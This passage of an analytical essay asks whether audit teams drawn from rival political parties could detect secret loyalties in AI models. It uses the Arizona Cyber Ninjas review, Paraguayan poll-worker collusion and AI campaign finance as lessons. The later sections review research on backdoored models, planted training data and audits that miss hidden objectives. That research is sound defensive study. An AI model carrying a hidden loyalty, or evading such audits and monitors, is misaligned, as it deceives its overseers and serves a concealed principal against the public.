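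The law would still have to specify whether the model keeps running while the reports conflict. If it does by default, the suspect's party can keep it in use just by disagreeing, but if a single hostile report can shut it down, either party can disable a model it dislikes. For a model in a ministry, a compromise would be to suspend its most sensitive uses for a few months while a second group of neutral engineers repeats the disputed tests on new prompts.

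## What happened when one faction ran the audit in Arizona

In 2021, Republicans in the Arizona Senate took all 2.1 million ballots from the state's largest county and hired a firm to recount them. Democrats had no say in who counted them or how. The result was close to the official one, but the review gave people who doubted the election new reasons to doubt it.

### How the Senate got the ballots

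Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by 10,457 votes, about 0.3% of the total. He won Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, by 45,109. Before the Senate's review began, the county had volunteers from the political parties count about 47,000 ballots by hand, and they found no discrepancies with the machines. Two federally accredited laboratories also examined the machines for the county's board of supervisors, which had four Republicans and one Democrat, and found no problems.

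On 12 January 2021, the Senate's president, Karen Fann, and the chair of its judiciary committee, Warren Petersen, subpoenaed the ballots and machines. Maricopa County's *Correcting the Record* (2022) gives the county's account of what followed. The subpoena also called county officials to a hearing the next morning, but when they arrived there was no hearing. The county asked a court whether it could lawfully hand over the ballots. When the court ruled that it could, the Senate had nowhere to put them. The county delivered them in April to the Veterans Memorial Coliseum, an arena in Phoenix.

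### Who did the work and who paid

The Arizona Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida cybersecurity company with no experience of auditing election results (Rabinowitz, 2026, *FBI obtains records related to Arizona Senate audit of Maricopa County*). The Senate rejected formal proposals from two more experienced firms without giving reasons, and Cyber Ninjas hadn't submitted one.

That account of the contract comes from *Report on the Cyber Ninjas Review* (Burden and Grayson, 2021), published during the count. Barry Burden is a political scientist, and Trey Grayson is a Republican former secretary of state of Kentucky. They also report that Doug Logan, who ran Cyber Ninjas, had publicly supported claims that fraud cost Donald Trump the election. Logan had written material to help members of Congress object to the result.

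The Senate agreed to pay $150,000, although the rejected bids ranged from $450,000 to $8 million. Private donors made up the difference. In July 2021, Cyber Ninjas disclosed that it had received about $5.7 million from five groups led by Trump's supporters. The largest gift was $3.25 million from the America Project, founded by the businessman Patrick Byrne. A group led by Michael Flynn, Trump's former national security adviser, gave nearly $1 million.

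The Senate was the official client, but donors paid the firm about 38 times as much as the Senate did. ProPublica reported that the firm also took direction from Trump's allies. Two weeks before the count began, Arizona's governor had signed a law that banned private money for running elections.

### Counting from a spinning stand

At each table, one person put ballots on a revolving stand and turned it to show each ballot to three counters, who recorded its votes for president and senator on separate tally sheets. Burden and Grayson watched the video feed and found that a ballot usually took two to six seconds to pass all three. After 50 or 100 ballots, the counters compared totals. If two of them agreed and the third was within two votes, they accepted the figure the two agreed on.

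In Arizona's official hand counts, people from different parties look at the same ballot and agree on it before moving to the next. At the Coliseum, counters could see that their totals differed, but not which ballot caused the difference.

Burden and Grayson calculated that an error of two votes in every 100 could add up to 42,000 ballots, four times Biden's statewide margin. To reach that total, every table would have to make the largest permitted error in the same direction. If each of 21,000 batches was off by two votes in a random direction, the errors would mostly cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 290 votes (2 × √21,000). Carelessness alone was therefore unlikely to change the winner, but counters who all leaned the same way could have shifted the result by much more.

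Cyber Ninjas had promised to screen out workers with strong political opinions, but one of its counters was Anthony Kern, a Republican former legislator who had been a Trump elector and whose name was on some of the ballots.

The procedures also changed during the count. Workers had blue pens on the counting floor until a reporter pointed out that the ink could alter how a scanner read a ballot. They examined ballots under ultraviolet light for a while, then stopped. The Los Angeles Times' *White House widens its probe of 2020 election as it obtains records* (2026) reports that some looked for bamboo fibres, on the theory that someone had smuggled in ballots from Asia. The subcontractor that had designed the hand count left in May, with only about a third of the ballots counted.

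Security was poor too. Local journalists entered the arena on four consecutive days and got near the ballots and equipment without anyone asking them to leave. Another subcontractor copied county election data and took it to Montana. Katie Hobbs, Arizona's Democratic secretary of state, advised the county not to use its voting machines again because election officials had lost control of them.

Hobbs sent observers, who could take notes but had no say in how the counting tables worked. They reported that the count began before anyone had shared written procedures, which came out only after a lawsuit. Workers also had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Outside complaints led to some improvements, but by then many ballots had already gone through the old procedure.

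### The result and the list of suspicions

Cyber Ninjas presented its findings on 24 September 2021. Its *Maricopa County Forensic Election Audit* (2021) gives Biden 99 more votes than the official count and Trump 261 fewer, increasing Biden's lead by 360. The report calls this the audit's most important finding and says there was no reliable evidence of material changes to the paper ballots.

But most of the findings concerned voters and records. By the county's tally, these findings cast doubt on 53,304 ballots, more than five times Biden's statewide margin. The largest group was 23,344 mail ballots from people who had moved, according to a commercial address database. Another 5,295 were possible double votes, which the firm found by searching for people in different counties who shared a full name and birth year.

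The firm said that it expected some errors in the address data and that people with matching names might be different voters. But it labelled the address finding "critical" and the double votes "high", and those labels were much easier to repeat than the caveats.

Even a fairly accurate database can wrongly flag many voters. The county received about 1.9 million early ballots, so a database that was wrong about only 1.2% of those voters would flag about 23,000 people by mistake. Burden warned before the presentation that such databases can be incomplete and out of date, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Report affirms Biden victory in Arizona as Maricopa County pushes back*.

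Trump praised the findings and falsely claimed that they showed fraud, as Good Morning America's *GOP-led review of Arizona ballots reaffirms Biden's win* reports.

### What later checks found

The county reviewed each claim and published its reply in January 2022. It judged 41 of the claims inaccurate, 22 misleading and 13 false. Of the 53,304 ballots, it found problems with 87, or about 0.16%. It may have counted 50 of those twice. The other 37 involved voters who might have voted more than once, and the county referred them to the state attorney general.

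Many of the other suspicions had ordinary explanations. For example, a subcontractor had found 17,126 duplicate images of ballot envelopes. The county takes a second image when a voter corrects a problem with a signature, but it counts only one ballot. The county had offered to answer questions during the review and said that Cyber Ninjas never sent any. The county was defending its own work, so outside checks of its answers mattered.

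Investigators for Mark Brnovich, the Republican attorney general, looked into all 282 people whom Cyber Ninjas had listed as dead voters and found that only one had been dead at the time of the election. According to KAWC (2022), they also checked 409 names from other sources and 5,943 from a further report, and found only a handful of possible cases. In 2023, his Democratic successor, Kris Mayes, released internal records that Brnovich had not published before leaving office. They showed that his staff had found no evidence of widespread fraud.

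The hand count also had problems. Benny White, a Republican from Pima County, examined the firm's own database with two other retired election specialists. They couldn't reproduce the totals that Logan had announced (White, Moore and Halvorsen, 2021, *Review of Arizona Senate “Forensic Audit” Hand Count and Machine Count Reports*).

Some of the confusion was about ballots that machines can't read, such as damaged ones and those in Braille. Officials copy these votes onto clean ballots and count the copies. Cyber Ninjas counted the originals instead, because it believed there were too many copies. But it had mistaken 1,142 originals for copies. The table shows how counting originals instead of copies affects the result.

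| Count | Trump | Biden | Biden's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official result | 995,665 | 1,040,774 | 45,109 |
| Cyber Ninjas' announcement | 995,404 | 1,040,873 | 45,469 |
| Firm's database, with originals | 995,540 | 1,040,907 | 45,367 |
| Firm's database, with copies | 997,032 | 1,041,767 | 44,735 |

White and colleagues accuse Cyber Ninjas of making up its figures. Their evidence doesn't quite prove that, because bad record-keeping could also explain a total that nobody can reproduce. They think it illogical that Biden gained votes when the firm counted 994 fewer ballots, but this is possible because 832 of the missing ballots were for the Libertarian candidate or in the category for write-in, blank and invalid votes.

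Their claims about the method are better supported. All three counters agreed on the presidential totals for only 78.7% of the groups of ballots. The firm also never compared its batches with the county's, so it couldn't have traced a discrepancy to its source. Logan himself called the recounts "screwy" in private text messages, according to ProPublica.

In every version in the table, Biden's lead is within 400 votes of the official figure. But the "99 and 261" figures that news reports treated as confirmation were unreliable, and the earlier checks by the parties and laboratories are better reasons to trust the official count.

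### The Senate's defence

The senators defended their subpoenas by arguing that the purpose of the investigation was election integrity, according to White and colleagues. After Brnovich reported on the dead voters, Fann thanked his office for answering questions from voters and lawmakers with serious concerns, and called this step of his investigation critical to restoring confidence (News From The States' *Brnovich*). In responding to the county's rebuttal, she focused on the 50 double-counted ballots and the few possible illegal votes, and said she looked forward to improving election procedures (Fronteras Desk's *Maricopa County debunks 'falsehoods' in Senate GOP's election audit*).

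This defence has some merit. Legislatures are entitled to investigate elections, and the Senate published a count that disappointed many of its supporters. When the firm's hand count didn't match the official number of ballots, Fann ordered a separate machine count of the ballots, which came within 121 of the county's total.

Cyber Ninjas' review was meant to protect election integrity, so the company should have investigated its suspicions before publishing them. It left much of that work to the attorney general, and the public did not learn for ten months that 281 of the 282 "dead" voters had been alive.

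### The FBI's request in 2026

The review's records became part of a federal investigation five years later. In March 2026, Petersen, by then the Senate's president, said he had given them to the FBI in response to a grand jury subpoena. The county told NPR that it hadn't received a subpoena (*Top Arizona lawmaker says he's complied with a subpoena for 2020 election*, 2026). Trump welcomed the news, while Mayes accused his administration of using federal law enforcement as a weapon.

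The subpoena covered digital data, which may include scans and photographs of ballots. The county had destroyed the original ballots after two years, as state law requires, so nobody can check those images against the paper. AI auditors could face the same problem if a developer deletes an old model and leaves only the auditors' records. A neutral custodian should therefore keep a sealed copy of any model whose audit might lead to a dispute.

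### What a balanced team would have changed

A balanced team would have prevented the one-sided choice of auditor. Democrats with an equal say would surely have rejected a firm whose head had already claimed the election was fraudulent. They might also have objected to Kern as a counter, or at least put a Democrat at his table.

Including both parties in the audit wouldn't automatically have fixed the funding. If each had brought its own donors, the better-funded side could have hired more investigators and kept them working longer. To prevent that, both sides would have needed to draw on the same public budget.

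Including both parties would have helped only partly with the missing procedures and weak security. A rival would have had a strong reason to ask for written rules before the first ballot was counted, and to object when someone took data to Montana. But a Democrat with no election experience might not have known that blue ink can confuse a scanner. Arizona's official hand count had members of different parties, detailed rules and trained staff, so we can't tell from its clean result how much the mix of parties contributed.

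A rival would also have needed the power to stop counting at a table until someone fixed the problem. The secretary of state's observers noticed many of the problems but didn't have that power. The Arizona Democratic Party went to court over the review, so its nominees might have used every objection to prevent the count instead of improving it. A neutral official who could rule on objections within a day would have reduced that risk.

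Perhaps the most useful change would have been to let the county reply before publication. With a few weeks to examine the list of suspicions, the county could have explained the duplicate envelopes, and investigators could have contacted the supposedly dead voters. The firm could then have dropped most of the list or published the answers beside it.

Party membership also only roughly predicts who will object. Republicans commissioned the review, but Grayson, White, Brnovich and most of the county's supervisors were Republicans too. Their criticism was harder to dismiss as partisan than criticism from Democrats would have been. A law that reserved half the seats on an AI audit for each party wouldn't ensure that either party nominated people willing to criticize their own side.

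### Why a model would leave more room for suspicion

Trump's supporters provided most of the money and chose the firm that counted the ballots, but the firm still couldn't report that Trump had won, because the paper ballots limited what it could plausibly claim. Nothing similar limited its list of suspicious voters, since the firm decided which patterns looked odd and didn't have to explain them before publishing.

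An audit of an AI model for secret loyalties would produce much more evidence of the second kind. Suppose Republican auditors collect 50,000 replies from a model and find no proof that it serves a Democratic governor. They could still publish 600 replies that seem a little kind to the governor. Without the auditors having said anything false, the party could describe these as hundreds of suspicious answers, even though they make up only 1.2% of the total.

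Brnovich's investigators could establish whether a voter was alive, but nobody can settle in the same way whether a kind reply about the governor reflects a secret loyalty, a harmless habit or a fair judgement. The developer could offer an innocent explanation for each of the 600 replies, but like Maricopa County it would be defending its own work, and there might be no independent record to check it against. Auditors who publish such a list should therefore also have to publish the model's replies about comparable politicians, so that readers can see whether the replies about the governor are unusual.

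## Loyalties that every seated faction shares

Adding Democrats to the Arizona review would have helped to protect Biden's votes, but the Libertarian candidate's supporters would still have had nobody at the counting tables. Rivals have much less reason to speak up for an outsider than for themselves, and if both gain from the outsider's loss, both have a reason to keep quiet.

### Who counts the votes in Paraguay

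In Paraguay, the parties count the votes instead of just watching. Each voting table has three poll workers, and the three largest parties in the legislature can name one each. The Colorado Party, which ruled under the dictatorship that ended in 1989, and its main opponent, the Liberal Party, have always had one seat each. In 2018 the third went to Frente Guasu, a left-wing alliance. Any two workers can outvote the third. In 2018 officials discarded the ballots after the count.

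Duarte and Carrizosa (2024), in *Getting a Seat at the (Electoral) Table*, studied the 21,211 tables in that year's general election. Poll workers wrote their identity numbers on the tally sheets, so the researchers could look up which party each one supported. On election day, substitutes replaced more than a third of the workers the parties had registered. Colorado and Liberal supporters took most of the vacant places, while Frente Guasu lost many of its seats. One party ended up with a majority at more than a third of the tables.

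Paraguay assigns voters to a school's tables alphabetically, so Duarte and Carrizosa could compare tables within the same school, as Casas and colleagues did in Argentina. They checked that surnames didn't predict party membership, and they controlled for each party's share of the voters at a table because parties decide where to send people partly based on that share.

Parties did slightly better at tables where they had a majority of the poll workers. Across all six races, Colorado gained about 0.5 percentage points when it had two workers and the Liberals had one, and the Liberals lost about 0.4. The largest effects were in races for regional councils, where an opposing party lost up to 1.1 points. An earlier version of the paper, Duarte and Carrizosa (2023), reported a largest loss of 2 points. The 2025 version still contains one estimate near 2, but it comes from just 17 tables where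 all three workers were Liberals, and the researchers treat it with caution. They list the 2025 version without a journal, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

### What happened to the small parties

The presidency and each governorship went to the single candidate with the most votes, while the other four races, including the Senate, divided seats in proportion to votes. The table shows how the smaller parties' combined vote share differed from their share at polling tables with one Colorado worker, one Liberal and one outsider (someone registered with neither party).

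| Poll workers at the table | President and governors | Proportional races |
|---|---|---|
| Two Colorado, one Liberal | +0.07 points | −0.23 points |
| Two Liberal, one Colorado | −0.08 points | −0.22 points |
| Two Colorado, one outsider | +0.09 points | +0.05 points |

In proportional races, the smaller parties lost about 0.2 percentage points when only the two large parties counted the votes, whichever of them had the majority. With about 110 valid votes per table, they lost roughly one vote for every four tables. The positive figures and the −0.08 are too small to distinguish from zero, so the smaller parties had no measurable loss when an outsider sat with two Colorado workers, even though those two could always outvote the outsider.

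The 2023 version calls this pattern collusion. Two large parties can both win seats by dividing a small party's votes between them, but only one can win a presidency. One Senate tally sheet looks like this kind of deal. Someone had visibly altered it to give Colorado and the Liberals 15 extra votes each, and to take 20 and 10 votes from two small parties that had no worker at the table. *El efecto de los mesarios sobre los resultados electorales del Paraguay* (Carrizosa and Duarte, 2022) also quotes someone who recalled saying at a table, "you don't exist, here we are the law", while the traditional parties reached an agreement.

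Duarte and Carrizosa are more careful in the 2024 version, with good reason. Several small parties had joined a Liberal-led alliance for the presidential race, so Liberal workers who defended the alliance's votes were defending their own. In most proportional races the Liberals ran separately and could stop defending the small parties' votes, which would then be lost through neglect, without any deal. The researchers also couldn't establish how the votes moved. Turnout and blank votes didn't change as they would be expected to under cheating, and tables with a one-party majority tended to reject slightly fewer ballots rather than more.

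When the researchers simulated the election with one Colorado worker, one Liberal and one outsider at every table, the only change was that one regional council seat went from Colorado to the Liberals. But they compared tables within each school, so they would have missed any cheating that affected all of a school's tables equally.

An AI audit could fail because two parties agree to ignore a hidden loyalty that suits them both. It could also fail because neither party spends its limited time on a loyalty that harms only people without a seat on the audit team.

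### What it costs to keep auditors quiet

Economists have studied the first possibility. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence the worker wants hidden, and can conceal it but can't forge it. The worker will therefore offer a bribe, so to get the evidence, the owner has to offer the supervisor at least as much to reveal it as the worker would to hide it.

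A second auditor can make a cover-up more expensive. Suppose a secret loyalty is worth 10 to the politician it serves, and each auditor would gain 6 from exposing it. The politician could profitably bribe one auditor to stay silent, but bribing both would cost 12, more than the loyalty is worth.

Now suppose the loyalty also benefits each auditor's own faction. If g is the most the politician would pay, r is what an auditor gains by exposing the loyalty, and b is what the auditor's faction gains from leaving it in place, then the politician can keep two auditors quiet when

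g > 2 × (r − b)

If b is 2, buying silence costs 8, which the politician can afford. If b is 7, both auditors would rather keep quiet even without a bribe, so the second auditor adds no protection.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort, in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999), studied dividing supervision between two regulators who each learn only part of the truth. A company finds it harder to strike a deal with either because neither knows what the other has found. This favours giving each faction its own parallel audit. A joint team with a shared log is better at preventing selective reporting, but its members know exactly what they would have to agree to hide.

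Parties that work together on many audits could also trade favours, with each ignoring a loyalty that serves the other. Duarte and Carrizosa looked for a similar trade in Paraguay, where a small party might help a large one in the presidential race in return for help in the Senate race. They found no sign of it. That is mildly reassuring, but two large parties that expect to face each other for decades have more to trade.

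### A blind spot that extra auditors can't remove

If four auditors each miss half of all secret loyalties and their mistakes are independent, all four will miss a given loyalty about 6% of the time (0.5⁴).

Now suppose that a fifth of possible loyalties are ones that all four would tolerate, and that each auditor still misses half of the rest. The team's miss rate becomes

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴ = 25%

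A fifth auditor with the same tolerance lowers the miss rate to 22.5%. Ten such auditors would miss 20.1%, and adding more could never bring the rate below 20%. But if the fifth auditor doesn't share the others' tolerance and catches half of all loyalties, the miss rate falls to 12.5%, a larger reduction than six more auditors with the same tolerance would achieve.

This works only if the outsider can publish the evidence without anyone else's approval, because a rule that requires a vote from each large party would block the finding.

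The figure of one fifth is invented, and the real figure would probably rise over time, because anyone who knows which factions have seats can work out which loyalties they would all tolerate. A careful attacker would choose one of those.

### Loyalty to the home state

A likely example is loyalty to the developer's home country. Suppose an American model writes slightly weaker security code for foreign ministries so that American intelligence agencies can break into their systems. Republican and Democratic auditors might both find this and consider it patriotic. If the arrangement were classified, exposing it could also be a crime.

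Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments over the second half of the twentieth century. From 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned the company and rigged many of the machines so they could read customers' messages. The Germans left in the early 1990s, the CIA stayed until 2018, and the public learned the full story only in 2020. Republicans and Democrats each held the presidency for long periods during those decades, and no administration exposed the operation. It isn't clear how many politicians in either party knew about it, so this isn't proof that both parties approved. But the case shows that a product can secretly serve a state for decades while the people it harms have no say in how that state oversees its spies.

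Democrats and Republicans might not readily tolerate a hidden loyalty to the US intelligence agencies, because both parties have members who oppose secret surveillance. A model with that loyalty would also serve the president who directs the agencies, which should worry the party out of power. But that party expects to win back the presidency and may prefer to inherit the advantage.

### Loyalty to a developer that funds both parties

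Both parties might also hesitate to expose a model that serves its developer if the developer or its executives help fund their campaigns. Federal records from 2026 show that large sums of AI money reached both parties.

Much of it went through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. The largest network that favours light regulation is Leading the Future. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that by March 2026 it had received $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and a combined $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received $10 million by February, according to the tracker, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the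 midterms* (2026) reports that each received another $10 million in the second quarter.

Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation, also has a Democratic and a Republican arm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given $40 million to an affiliated non-profit, though Anthropic (2026) states that the non-profit can't use this money to influence elections. Anthropic's employees also fund a smaller committee, AnthroPAC, which gives directly to candidates.

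| Group | To or for Democrats | To or for Republicans | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, transfers to its two arms | $20 million | $20 million | June 2026 |
| Public First network, spending in support of candidates | $15.6 million | $4.7 million | July 2026 |
| AnthroPAC, gifts to candidates | $94,250 | $104,000 | 1 December 2026 |

The Public First figures come from the campaign-finance site Citation Needed, and the AnthroPAC figures come from the list of gifts in Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026). AnthroPAC also gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that run the two parties' House and Senate campaigns.

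Both networks had spent much more by the end of the campaign. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's total at at least $54 million and Public First's at over $63 million, by the latter group's own count. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 had won when the report appeared, with two races undecided. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, spent more than $445 million. Brockman had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

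These donations could raise b in the inequality above by giving a party something to lose if it embarrasses a developer. They are not evidence that anyone has distorted an audit, and most came from individuals, who may have given for reasons unrelated to any company's models. AnthroPAC's $15,000 gifts are too small to matter much to a national party committee, but a network that can spend $20 million in support of each party is harder to ignore.

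The threat of opposition may persuade politicians more than any gift. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says the AI industry's new super PACs copy a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a large fund to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. If a politician backs down before the group spends anything, the threat's effect won't appear in spending records.

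There is also good reason to doubt that this money would keep both parties quiet, because the two networks often oppose each other. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary there in June after Leading the Future's side spent about $8 million to defeat him and Public First's side spent $15 million to support him. A politician whom one network helped might welcome an audit that embarrassed a company linked to the other.

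In Florida's 25th district, AI groups had even helped both parties' nominees in the primaries. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC figures, reports that Think Big spent $310,000 supporting the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican, Scott Singer. Each nominee might welcome an audit of the other's backers, but both might be wary of a law that exposed every developer to audits.

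Politicians also don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. A party that exposed a disloyal model might therefore gain enough votes to outweigh the donations it lost.

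### Remedies and what they cost

Bringing in foreign auditors is the most direct remedy for a home-state loyalty. A Brazilian ministry that uses an American model has no reason to tolerate a hidden loyalty to the US government. But a developer would be reluctant to show its weights to a foreign government, and its own government might forbid it. If the foreign auditor can only question the model and catches only a tenth of loyalties, adding that auditor to the four-person team lowers the miss rate from 25% to 22.5%, no better than adding a fifth auditor like the first four.

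Friendly or neutral countries may also fail to expose a loyalty that every seated faction shares. West Germany was a partner in Crypto AG, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that Switzerland's intelligence service had known about the company's rigged cipher machines since 1993. A hostile country would be keener to expose a loyalty, but also to invent one. Foreign auditors should therefore probably choose suspects and write test prompts, while engineers whom the developer trusts run the tests inside a secure enclave and send back the model's full replies.

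Randomly drawn citizens don't depend on campaign donors, which makes them a good safeguard against a developer's influence. They are a weaker safeguard against a home-state loyalty, because many of them might support it. Suppose 30% of citizens would object to a model that secretly helped their country's spies. A random draw of two citizens would include at least one objector 51% of the time, and a draw of four would include one 76% of the time. The citizens would also need experts to explain the evidence, and those experts might tolerate the same loyalties the parties do.

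Reserving seats for an excluded group helps only if the group can fill them, and Frente Guasu couldn't fill many of its seats in Paraguay. The established parties paid their own workers, which put poorer parties at a disadvantage. An audit law could use public funds to pay every member and a substitute, and could leave a seat empty rather than give it to another faction. This would mean paying more salaries and letting more people learn the developer's secrets. Paraguay's results suggest that including even one outsider without a veto may justify these drawbacks, though an outsider who can recognise a stolen vote won't necessarily be able to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI model.

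Rewards for whistleblowers make it more expensive to keep auditors quiet. In the earlier example, where b was 2, the politician could keep both auditors quiet for 8. A reward of 3 for each would raise the price to 14, more than the politician would pay. But when b is 7, each reward would have to be more than 6 to have the same effect. The offer should also cover the developer's employees, who may be the people most able to claim a reward because they could have seen someone plant the loyalty.

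The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases, but an AI audit might not lead to a fine, so there may be no money to share. If the government funded the rewards itself, it could refuse to pay someone who exposed a model's loyalty to the government. An independent fund could avoid this problem, but it would need to reward only evidence that others could reproduce, because large rewards attract false accusations.

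The easiest remedy is to publish the list of principals the auditors tested for. If each party names ten politicians from the other side, the list of 20 could look thorough but omit intelligence agencies, major donors and the developer's chief executive. Readers could spot those gaps without technical knowledge. A law could also require every audit to test for loyalty to the home government, the developer and its owners, even if no faction named them.

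Publishing the names also helps attackers by showing them which principals auditors tend to overlook. Sealing the list until the audit is over protects that audit but not the next one. Auditors would also need to record how thoroughly they tested for loyalty to each name. Otherwise, they could list the developer's chief executive, ask the model three easy questions and report that they had found nothing.

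## Whether auditors' incentives matter if a loyalty cannot be detected

Suppose a Republican and a Democrat both badly want to know whether a model has a secret loyalty, and the developer gives them everything they ask for. They will still find nothing if none of their tests can tell a model with such a loyalty from one without it. Rivalry may help with two of the four conditions for exposure, looking and reporting, but neither matters if the method can't work.

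### How a clean report could do harm

An audit that can't detect a loyalty could be worse than no audit, because people may act on its result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is disloyal. A ministry uses it to draft routine letters, where a disloyal model would do 1 unit of damage. If an audit finds nothing, the ministry will also let it summarise intelligence reports, raising the damage a disloyal model would do to 10 units. This audit always finds nothing, so the chance of disloyalty stays at 5% and the expected damage rises from 0.05 units to 0.5.

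If the audit catches a share h of disloyal models, and the ministry stops using any model it flags, the expected damage is

0.05 × (1 − h) × 10

This is lower than 0.05 only if h is above 90%, and nobody seems to have published a hit rate for secret loyalties in a leading commercial model, let alone one that high. The ministry might gain enough from the extra use to justify some extra risk. But if signatures from two rival factions make readers trust the result more, a joint audit could do more harm than an ordinary one. The principal might even welcome a joint audit because it could get the model into more important offices.

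The objection has some theoretical support. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain backdoored classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) from clean ones. The proof covers particular constructions, not every language model with a hidden loyalty, and experiments are needed to measure how often auditors fail in practice.

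### What blind audits have found

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test in which researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are programs that rate a model's replies during training. The researchers had invented 52 biases for these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The teams first explored freely, then received one example of the odd behaviour and had to explain it and list the model's other odd behaviours.

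The three teams that had the model and a sample of its training data all succeeded. On the best team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes. The fourth team could only question the model and failed.

All four teams were presumably trying to win, so access explains the difference in their results better than motive does. But if one team was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also warns that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

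Looking inside the model helped to explain its behaviour. When it put chocolate in an omelette, a search of the training data for similar text found only recipes. But the model's internal activity included concepts related to reward models' preferences. The researchers switched these concepts on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Similar evidence could help rival auditors agree on why a model was kind to a governor.

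Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. One behaviour was a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An audit succeeded if any of the agent's 10 final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
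|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus reports from the automated auditor Petri | 30.9% |
| Conversation, plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, plus software that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |

The best tool needed only black-box access, which it used to try many varied prompts on the model. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, and in two-thirds of those runs it never used the tool. Diligence can therefore matter even when access stays the same, which mildly supports the idea of using motivated auditors.

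But diligence didn't help much on the hardest group of models, where the average success rate was 22.2% and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. The agent had no client to please, so payment can't explain its failures.

The agent's success also varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. Using only conversation, it noticed a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but noticed one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16. With a tool for reading internal activity, it noticed the scepticism in 8 of 16 runs, and with some other tools, in 14 or 15.

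Another behaviour, in which the model gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally, resembles favouritism towards a company. Conversation rarely revealed this, but a tool that had the model write the user's side of many conversations led the agent to identify it in 14 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 15 of 16 on another.

These success rates don't carry over directly to a real audit for secret loyalties. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools partly on models with the pro-Russian loyalty, so the results may overstate how well those tools find it. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm on a model without one. An auditor who named ten possible principals and was right about one would have made nine false accusations.

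Engineers who receive a faction's list of suspects could stop looking for anyone else, as the Petri result suggests. When the agent read Petri's reports, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did without them, and in half of those runs it used the questions to follow up suspicions raised in the reports.

Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Evil Twin?*, gave auditors pairs of similar models and asked which one had a hidden behaviour. One small model subtly promoted the detergent brand Tide. The auditors got it to invent companies with Tide-themed names by prompting it about relevant subjects, but most attempts to find the behaviour in the model's internals failed. Balappanawar and colleagues conclude that auditors of language models need hints about what to look for, although in another round their team recovered a model's hidden instructions without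 a hint. The auditors also had a clean twin for comparison, which auditors of a commercial model would not have.

### Searching the training data

Auditors may do better to look for a hidden loyalty in the training data than in the finished model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* sampled 100 random conversations from each of several sets of training data, and an AI monitor rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. For the three diluted sets, the table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 came from the planted data.

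| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Planted conversations among these |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The monitor became less precise as the planted share fell, though the numbers are very small. Lamerton and Roger argue that one correct flag is enough to start an investigation. That seems right, especially since questioning the models trained on these three sets revealed almost nothing, even when the auditor knew the principal's name.

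However, planted documents would make up a much smaller share of real training data. In each of the three samples, the monitor gave a 5 to two ordinary conversations, or about 2% of them. It also gave a 5 to roughly 40% of the planted conversations expected in a sample of that size. At these rates, if the training data had a million ordinary documents and 250 planted ones, the monitor would flag 20,000 ordinary documents and 100 planted ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct.

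A suspect's name could make this search much easier. If every planted document mentioned a certain senator, and only 2,000 of the ordinary ones did, auditors could search just the documents that name the senator. They would get the same 100 correct flags but only 40 false ones. This is the most promising technical use for a faction's suspicions, but nobody has tested it on a secret loyalty in a commercial model's training data.

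The planted documents might not mention the senator at all. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which defenders missed planted data even though they knew exactly what the attack was targeting. They think searching for the data behind one suspected behaviour is more feasible than filtering out every kind of planted data, but they still list that search as an open problem. Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might evade data monitoring entirely.

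### Whether rivals would get more evidence

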